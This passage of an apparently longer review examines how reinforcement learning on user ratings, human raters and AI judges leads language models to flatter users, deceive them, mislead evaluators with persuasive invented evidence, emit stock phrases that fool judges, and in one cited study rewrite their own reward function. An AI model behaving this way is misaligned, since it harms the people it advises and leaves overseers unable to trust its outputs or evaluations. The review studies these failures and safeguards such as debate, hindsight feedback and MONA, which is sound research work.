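### Why tests and safeguards failed

The researchers ran the trained models through two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its response to a quiz question when the user suggests a different answer. The other checks whether it praises a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every user had rewarded harmful answers. When only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable,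 the trained model's scores matched those of the original model.

The tests missed the problem because they did not include the situations that triggered it. A model can give sound feedback on a poem and still encourage a dependent user to steal. An AI judge recognised the therapy and political cases when it examined conversations like those used in training, but it often missed subtle discouragement in the booking setting. Outside testers would find even this method difficult, since they rarely have the developer's training conversations.

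Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by mixing in standard safety data (examples of harmless and harmful answers). The safety data did not help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

The researchers' other safeguard was an AI judge that removed harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The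 judge let these conversations through even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

In the therapy and political settings, the model still learned to behave harmfully even though the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations. Some of the remaining conversations were borderline, and rewarding a model for mild encouragement can teach it to encourage more strongly. A filter that rejects only clear harm may therefore leave enough examples for the model to learn harmful behavior.

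### What simulated users can show

An obvious objection is that the researchers built the weakness into their simulated users, since they prompted a language model to approve of encouragement and then found that training produced it. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works, and that the experiments show harmful behaviour can emerge but don't measure how often it would.

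Their main reply is that only a few real users need to give feedback of this kind, since the model can learn to single them out. This argument is persuasive for the therapy setting. The booking setting doesn't require a gullible minority, because anyone might give a thumbs up to a confirmation that looks genuine.

The reply is less convincing about how quickly a commercial model would learn the behaviour. The simulation rated every conversation, while real users rate very few. User approval was also the only reward in most of these experiments, but companies normally combine it with rewards for accuracy and safety. Williams and colleagues did not test their method on real people because doing so would have been expensive and, in these settings, hard to justify ethically. Evidence about real users has to come from companies that have trained models on user feedback.

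### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, supported their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed the model's use of memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

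OpenAI's account does not include the weights, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data scores the flattering reply two points higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. If it has 60%, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. With a starting model that flatters 10% of the time and a penalty β of 0.2, the optimal policy flatters 0.3% of the time under the 90% weighting and 23% of the time under the 60% weighting, even though only the weights differ.

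OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. Its offline tests, which run a model on a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. But the measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used as a reward in training the update. A model trained to earn thumbs up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

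Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none specifically flagged sycophancy. The company's measurements were favourable, and it released the update despite the testers' impressions because trial users had responded well. It later said this had been the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

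OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and explain the known limitations of even small updates. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its general release. These changes address the main failures in the review, but OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs data as a reward.

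The incident shows that a sycophantic model can pass a large company's tests and please real users. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without that data.

### Training on heart reactions at Meta

In a Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how strongly they were rewarded for "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

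Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the chance that a reply would get one, using a million examples, 10% of which had received a heart. They combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They tested the three versions on Meta AI's users, with at least a million prompts for each.

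| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Training produced them by making the chatbot's tone generally more cheerful. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores fell in both versions that were trained with the new reward.

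The goodbyes were a clear case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version therefore began ending conversations for no reason and in some cases said goodbye in every reply. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

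Han and colleagues also found that the reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped with the refusals, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

They judged the moderate version a reasonable compromise. They also suggested counting hearts only when a reply scores well on helpfulness, so that a pointless goodbye would earn no reward from them. This could work well for failures that score poorly on helpfulness. The repeated goodbyes were easy to notice because they made no sense. But if a chatbot learned to agree with its users a little too often, the users might mistake this for good service, and the helpfulness reward might also score it highly.

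### What Claude's users approved of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

The researchers define a conversation as *disempowering* to the extent that it leads someone towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

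Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At the first rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

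False beliefs usually came from the user, and Claude confirmed them. In some conversations, it told people that everyday coincidences proved a conspiracy against them. Claude invented false beliefs itself much less often. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted against their own values. The real rates may be higher, because people do not always return to tell a chatbot what happened.

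Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average, whether the disempowerment concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. The pattern held across subjects, so it is not explained by differences in how users rate, say, relationship advice and programming.

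This is worrying for anyone who trains on such ratings, but it does not establish that users preferred the disempowering answers. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask for reassurance may simply rate generously. Some may also have wanted to hand over a decision, which is not always against their interests.

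The study is also limited because it covers one company's chatbot and analyzes each conversation separately. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed over that time. The classifier's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". The figures are better for showing where problems cluster than for measuring exactly how common they are.

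Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring reply from groups of increasing size. Picking from a larger group selects more strongly for whatever the reward model favours. The share of disempowering replies among those picked barely changed as the groups grew, which suggests that the reward model neither favoured nor discouraged disempowerment.

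This result is better than the thumbs data alone would suggest, and it fits OpenAI's view that a broader reward can limit the effect of user approval. But the reward model did not discourage disempowerment either. The prompts were artificial and the AI grader was somewhat inconsistent, so the experiment could have missed a small effect in either direction.

### What sycophantic answers do to people

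In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour. Randomised trials can show whether such sycophantic answers change people, because participants are assigned to receive them at random. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

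An earlier version of this research, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports effect sizes for two of the experiments. In one, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. Those who read sycophantic replies rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right than those who read other replies, and 1.45 points less willing to make amends. In the other, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives, and the same effects were smaller, at 1.04 and 0.49 points. Participants reported these intentions straight after the conversation and may have acted differently later.

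Sycophancy can also make people more certain without making them better informed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) supports this with a theoretical model and an experiment. When a system chose information to fit a person's hypothesis, the person became more confident in it but came no closer to the truth. A system could therefore mislead people with true statements by choosing which ones to present.

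Comparing a sycophantic chatbot with one that argues back can be misleading, because disagreement has effects of its own. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) therefore compares sycophantic systems with neutral ones, which present several views without taking sides, and adds a challenging system in two of its five studies. Finding human interaction harder and less satisfying would give people a reason to return to the chatbot instead of to friends. A company that rewarded its model for return visits could then mistake this harm for success.

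### Sycophancy in late 2026

A Stanford University study tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and that the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three weaknesses had grown worse, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. In November 2026, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* reported on a study by UNESCO and University College London, which found that users could quickly persuade popular models to abandon established facts about the climate.

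In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how instructions affect sycophancy in GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave the model either no special instructions or instructions to put accuracy first, be mildly agreeable, or be strongly sycophantic. On one test, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time by default, 54.8% when told to put accuracy first and 89.5% when told to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer to factual questions, the model's accuracy was 59.6% by default, 81.9% with the accuracy instructions and 8.7% with the strongly sycophantic ones.

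A few sentences of instruction therefore removed much of the sycophancy. The model could maintain its position more often than it did by default, so the default is partly the developer's choice.

Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot, and 198 others use one for feedback on their emails. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default, even though it was more accurate. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default. A developer who used these ratings as a reward would have a reason not to fix the default, but little reason to make it more flattering.

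Users may have rated the accuracy-first version lower for its manner as well as its honesty, although its instructions told it to remain respectful. A warmer version that was equally accurate might get higher ratings. The study also found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails, but only about 50 people used each version in each study, so it could have missed modest effects.

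None of these studies shows how much of today's sycophancy comes from training on user feedback. Williams and colleagues point out that models may also pick it up from the text they train on before reinforcement learning.

### Asking for feedback after the outcome is known

One remedy is to ask users to rate an answer only after they know how it turned out. Doing this with real people would be slow, and letting them suffer from bad advice would be unethical. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose *hindsight simulation*, in which a language model predicts what the user would do next and what would follow. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before rating the conversation.

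If U is the benefit that the user eventually gets, the two kinds of feedback estimate different things:

immediate feedback ≈ expected U, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight feedback ≈ expected U, given what the simulator predicts about the world

A chatbot can raise immediate feedback by making the user too optimistic. It cannot raise hindsight feedback that way, because the simulator makes predictions about the world without seeing the conversation. The simulator may make mistakes, but the chatbot's words do not cause them. The chatbot can still influence hindsight feedback through the user's decision, so it gets more reward by helping the user choose well.

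Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that helped people to shop, choose restaurants or pick courses. In the shopping task, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which ones had it. Buying nothing gave the customer a benefit of 0, and buying a television without 8K gave −1. For a suitable television, the benefit was the lowest price of any suitable one divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when the cheapest cost $800 got a benefit of 0.8.

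The researchers trained small Llama models on ratings from a larger one that played the customer. With immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero. In one example where none of the televisions had 8K, the chatbot trained with immediate feedback said that two did, while the one trained with hindsight feedback correctly said that none did.

They then asked 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots. The participants rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

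| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The harmful chatbot and the useful one received almost identical ratings before the outcome and clearly different ratings after it. An A/B test that counted only immediate ratings, as OpenAI's largely did, could not have distinguished them.

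The evidence that hindsight feedback reduces sycophancy is much weaker. On a separate test, where a lower score is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight feedback 0.667. Training a chatbot to describe televisions honestly seems to do little to stop it agreeing with people about other things.

Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because a simulator can easily check whether a television has 8K resolution. It would be much harder to simulate what happens over several years if someone leaves a partner or gives up a job. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages.

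Ratings given in hindsight can also fail when the conversation has changed the person giving them, a problem for any system judged by its users' final preferences. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users who regretted acting on Claude's advice gave fewer thumbs up than average, so later feedback would probably catch cases like theirs. But users who had adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs up than average, and most still held those beliefs at the end of the conversation. Asking them again later would help only if something had changed their minds in the meantime.

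## Training against raters and AI judges that can be misled

Ordinary users mostly rate answers by whether they like them. Paid raters have instructions, time set aside and sometimes a bonus for accuracy, and an AI judge can check far more answers than any team of people. Developers therefore use both to reward answers for being correct. But raters and judges make mistakes, and training rewards a policy for producing the kinds of wrong answers they miss.

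Suppose a system answers 60% of questions correctly, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of plainly wrong ones. If each accepted answer earns one point, the average reward is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

Now suppose the system learns to support its wrong answers with confident reasoning and invented evidence, and the judge accepts 70% of these persuasive errors. The average reward becomes

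0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82

The reward has risen by almost a third with no gain in accuracy. Anyone who relies on the judge is now worse off, because 34% of the answers it accepts are wrong, up from 13%. Without making its errors more convincing, the system would have had to raise its accuracy to about 89% to earn a reward of 0.82. That is usually much harder than learning to sound convincing.

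Persuasion also weakens the incentive to be right. While the system's errors are unpersuasive, replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the chance of acceptance from 20% to 90%. Once its errors are persuasive, the same improvement raises it only from 70% to 90%. A system that was persuasive and wrong every time would earn 0.70, more than the honest system earned at the start.

### Raters with three or ten minutes

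The first evidence that this happens with real people came from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people checked the work of small language models before and after RLHF. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote Python code to solve a problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the code worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Raters in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements.

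The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of code to train a reward model for programming, so they gave a reward when a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program.

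| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance, which was 50% because each question had two possible answers.

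Lack of effort doesn't explain the raters' higher error rates. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. Error rates rose for at least 71% of raters in each of the three comparisons, so a few gullible people did not produce the result.

The raters' comments suggest how the models misled them. Before RLHF, the reading model often argued for one answer and then for the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was plausible. The programming model learned to avoid the obvious errors that raters looked for first. Its code also became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs tended to pass. One program passed all of its rater's tests but only 27% of the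 full set. The model's attempt at the same problem before RLHF passed 58% of the full set but often failed the first test a rater tried.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. These models became more accurate, and their errors misled raters far less often. The calculation predicts this, because a system gains nothing by making its errors persuasive if wrong answers are never rewarded.

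### A flaw in the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed whether ordinary RLHF had caused these results. They examined the code and found that the reading model had received only the opening of each passage during training. They estimated that this omitted information needed to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, without any of the passage.

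A judge in that position accepts right and wrong answers equally often if they sound equally good, so a model can gain reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same answer letter (A or B) about 98% of the time and optimized the argument instead.

They then repaired the set-up for the general reward model by switching to a newer language model that could read long texts, giving the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, and letting the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but some of the original result may have come from the older model or other details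 of the training.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that the limited information was part of the design, since human raters often cannot check everything either. Many real jobs do have this limit, and a person with three minutes cannot read a long passage carefully. But the paper did not mention the limit and presented its training as standard practice. A developer who wanted correct answers would normally let the model read the text it was answering questions about.

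The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters, and they reran only one of the three comparisons. For the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that a strict limit on program length might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not test whether fixing these flaws would change the result.

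The original figures still show that those models misled those raters, but they are poor evidence of how often models trained with a well-run RLHF process would do the same. The true effect is probably smaller. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that it has already done so in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that anyone has yet measured how strong that incentive is with paid raters.

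### AI judges and the late collapse

An AI judge can process the whole text without running short of time, but a policy can also test the judge's weaknesses far more often than a person's. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school mathematics without showing it any correct answers. The reward for each solution was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator model assigned to "Yes" when prompted with "Is the answer correct?" In the main experiment, the model being trained was also the evaluator.

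At first, this raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as rewarding the model for matching the true answers did. But when the researchers continued training well beyond that point, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The solutions had become formulaic text that had little to do with the problem. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts compare the evaluator's weakness to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to say yes.

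Researchers tried averaging the verdicts of four language-model evaluators, three of them from other developers, hoping that a trick that worked on one would fail on the rest. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model had found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. Adding evaluators helps when they make different mistakes, but these apparently shared too many.

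Giving the evaluator a small amount of reliable information worked much better. The researchers showed it the true answer for a fraction of the problems and left it to judge the rest unaided. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when the evaluator had true answers for 10% of problems, and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%.

It is surprising that 1% was enough, since empty phrases could still earn reward on the other 99% of problems. Part of the reason may be that the reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gives to "Yes". A probability of 0.7 produces a reward of −0.36, but an evaluator that has seen the true answer and gives a probability of 0.0001 produces −9.2. A few such penalties can outweigh many small gains. Rentschler and Roberts also suggest that, because the model was its own evaluator, the checked problems may have kept its judgement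 of the others sound.

This safeguard is attractive for a developer with some trustworthy labels because it takes few resources. But the evidence for it comes from one small model and easy problems with single-number answers.

### Tampering with the reward itself

A system with access to the computer that runs its training could change its reward directly instead of persuading a rater. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks whose rewards were increasingly easy to exploit. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in a new task, although no earlier task had taught them to. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note that this happened less than 1% of the time, but that neither retraining the models to stop gaming tasks nor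 training them to be harmless eliminated it.

Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", meaning that the findings point towards a real risk but have serious limitations. They caution that the label is not an estimate of probability. Their rating rests on two studies, both conducted in artificial conditions. Denison and colleagues built a curriculum that led models step by step towards tampering. The other study found models cheating at tasks, but its prompts may have encouraged this. Neither study shows how readily a model would tamper with its reward in normal use. The review covers only models available by the middle of 2025, so it cannot show what more capable systems would do.

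### Training a critic to argue back

A judge that cannot find the flaw in an answer might still recognise it if someone pointed it out. This is the idea behind *debate*, in which one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a training method at Google DeepMind. They used competition mathematics so that they could check accuracy, but kept the true answers out of the training. Each round goes as follows:

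1. The *generator* reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. The *critic* reads the solution and writes a short critique. It is the same model as the generator, with different instructions.
3. The *judge*, a smaller and weaker model, reads both and decides whether the generator's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward, r, is the fraction of the eight verdicts in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r. If six verdicts favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
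5. An update improves the shared model in both roles. The judge is frozen, which means that it never changes.

Kenton and colleagues deliberately used a weak judge to imitate a situation they expect, in which developers use today's models to judge the training of more capable ones.

For comparison, they trained the same model without a critic. The reward rose throughout training, while accuracy rose and then fell. The generator learned to include comments in its solutions written as if by the judge or an opponent. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

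To track how well the judge was doing, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In the calculation at the start of this section, the judge's score would fall from 0.71 to 0.26 once the system's errors became persuasive. In the experiment, the score declined steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

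Debate also led to slightly better mathematics. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without. Rewarding the model for matching the true answers gave 77.3%, which serves as an approximate upper limit. The share of the gap that debate recovered is therefore

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

or 45%. The figure sounds more impressive than the improvement behind it, which is about two percentage points. It also depends on only three training runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with true answers.

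Stable accuracy matters more than a high peak because a developer with no true answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, and so cannot know when to stop training. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and stopping late did little harm. Debate slowed training, partly because half of each batch went to teaching the critic.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a correct one. In early experiments without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer, the judge tended to believe them, and the critic won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. When the judge is misled into rejecting correct answers along with wrong ones, the generator gains nothing from solving the problem.

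Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques longer than a set limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. This kept the game balanced, but it could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. With the 150-word limit, the critic already used bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate. The researchers think that a critic trained this way will hack the judge unless something restrains it.

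Instructions did not restrain the critic. One version of its prompt told it to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions, while another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, both versions behaved the same way, pointing out steps that the generator really had skipped but also quibbling over the wording of the problem. The reward had overridden the request for honesty. The same effect helped the researchers in another test, where they told the generator to give wrong answers and training taught it to solve the problems anyway.

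Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about a dishonest critic, because developers would keep only the generator's first answer when they released the model. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of the truth. This is reasonable where the accuracy of the answers is concerned, but the released model also played the critic, so it has practised misleading a judge. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception and sycophancy to future work.

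Wells and colleagues obtained a less favourable result at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, that study also trained models to debate mathematics before a weaker judge, and the generator became more accurate. But the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking grew worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the use of problems that the model had largely mastered before training, which they think led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting how long it could reason. This may be right, but nobody has tested it, and Kenton and colleagues' own critic behaved in much the same way before they limited the length of its responses. The results suggest that debate can make answers more accurate, but that its effect on the judge depends on how well the designer balances the two sides.

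Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting it to fifty words. The critic then bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. When the generator was allowed to reply to the critique, accuracy recovered to nearly that of the ordinary debate with the stronger judge.

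Mathematics is probably a favourable test because a critic can point to a line of algebra and the judge can check it. In a debate about whether someone should leave a job, there may be nothing like that to check, and Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

### Penalising false beliefs in dialogue

Debate is meant to help the judge recognize a misleading answer. Another approach is to measure how much a conversation misled the listener and subtract that from the reward. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, using an AI seller that had to persuade a simulated buyer to view a house. The seller knew five facts about the house, such as whether it had a garage. A language model estimated what the buyer believed about each fact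 before and after the conversation.

Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is

(distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) / number of messages from the seller

Suppose the buyer starts out undecided, giving each of the five facts a probability of 0.5, so the total distance from the truth is 2.5. If four messages leave the buyer certain but wrong about four facts and right about one, the distance becomes 4 and the score is (4 − 2.5) / 4 = 0.375. If they leave the buyer certain but wrong about only one fact and right about the other four, the distance becomes 1 and the score is −0.375, which means the conversation informed the buyer.

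Belief misalignment can detect when a seller creates a false impression without telling a lie, which a count of false statements would miss. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were, and their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with the count of false statements (0.61).

The researchers then trained a small Llama model to sell houses with this measure as a penalty. On a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1, the results included these:

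| Model | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before instruction training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama after instruction training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained on filtered examples | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning for success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning with the penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report a 77.6% reduction in deception, from 0.49 to 0.11. They describe the loss of performance as insignificant, but success at the task fell by about a quarter. Some loss is to be expected, since an honest seller will attract fewer people to a bad house. But honesty may not be the main cause. A model trained with a different algorithm to maximise success alone also scored only 0.40, so the training itself may have worked poorly. Training on filtered examples roughly halved the deception with almost no loss of task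 success, and a developer might reasonably prefer that until reinforcement learning does better.

Telling a model to be truthful was unreliable. A much larger Llama model given this instruction scored 0.75 for belief misalignment, worse than any model in the table.

The penalty has the same weakness as other rewards from an AI judge. A language model estimated the buyer's beliefs in both training and the final test, so a seller that learned to fool this model would look honest in both. The method also needs a list of true facts, which is available for a house but not for most personal advice. The penalty measures only false beliefs, so a seller that pressured an anxious buyer with accurate statements about rising prices would not be penalized.

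### Approval before the outcome

A system that acts over many steps can use an early step to make a later reward easier to earn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *multi-step reward hacking*. In their example, a programming model is rewarded first for writing correct tests and then for writing code that passes them. By writing correct but very easy tests, the model can get a high score for poor code.

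Suppose, using invented numbers, that easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point at the first step, but the code then earns 0.9 on easy tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the points from both steps, so it favors easy tests by 1.9 to 1.6. Training that counts only the current step gives 1 point either way, so it doesn't reward the learner for making the tests easy.

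Looking only one step ahead normally costs a system its ability to plan. Farquhar and colleagues make up for this by having an overseer judge how useful each action is likely to be later, and adding that judgement to the immediate reward. They call the method *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. If s is the situation and a the action, the two kinds of training maximise

ordinary training: r(s, a) + expected later rewards

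MONA: r(s, a) + the overseer's approval of a

The foresight now comes from the overseer, who gives approval before seeing what happens. If the overseer in the example thinks thorough tests are worth an extra 0.2, the model learns to write them. It has no incentive to prepare a trick for a later step, even one the overseer would never notice.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the programming task. Ordinary training produced easy tests, high scores, and code that failed a separate set of good tests. With the same feedback, MONA produced lower scores but better code.

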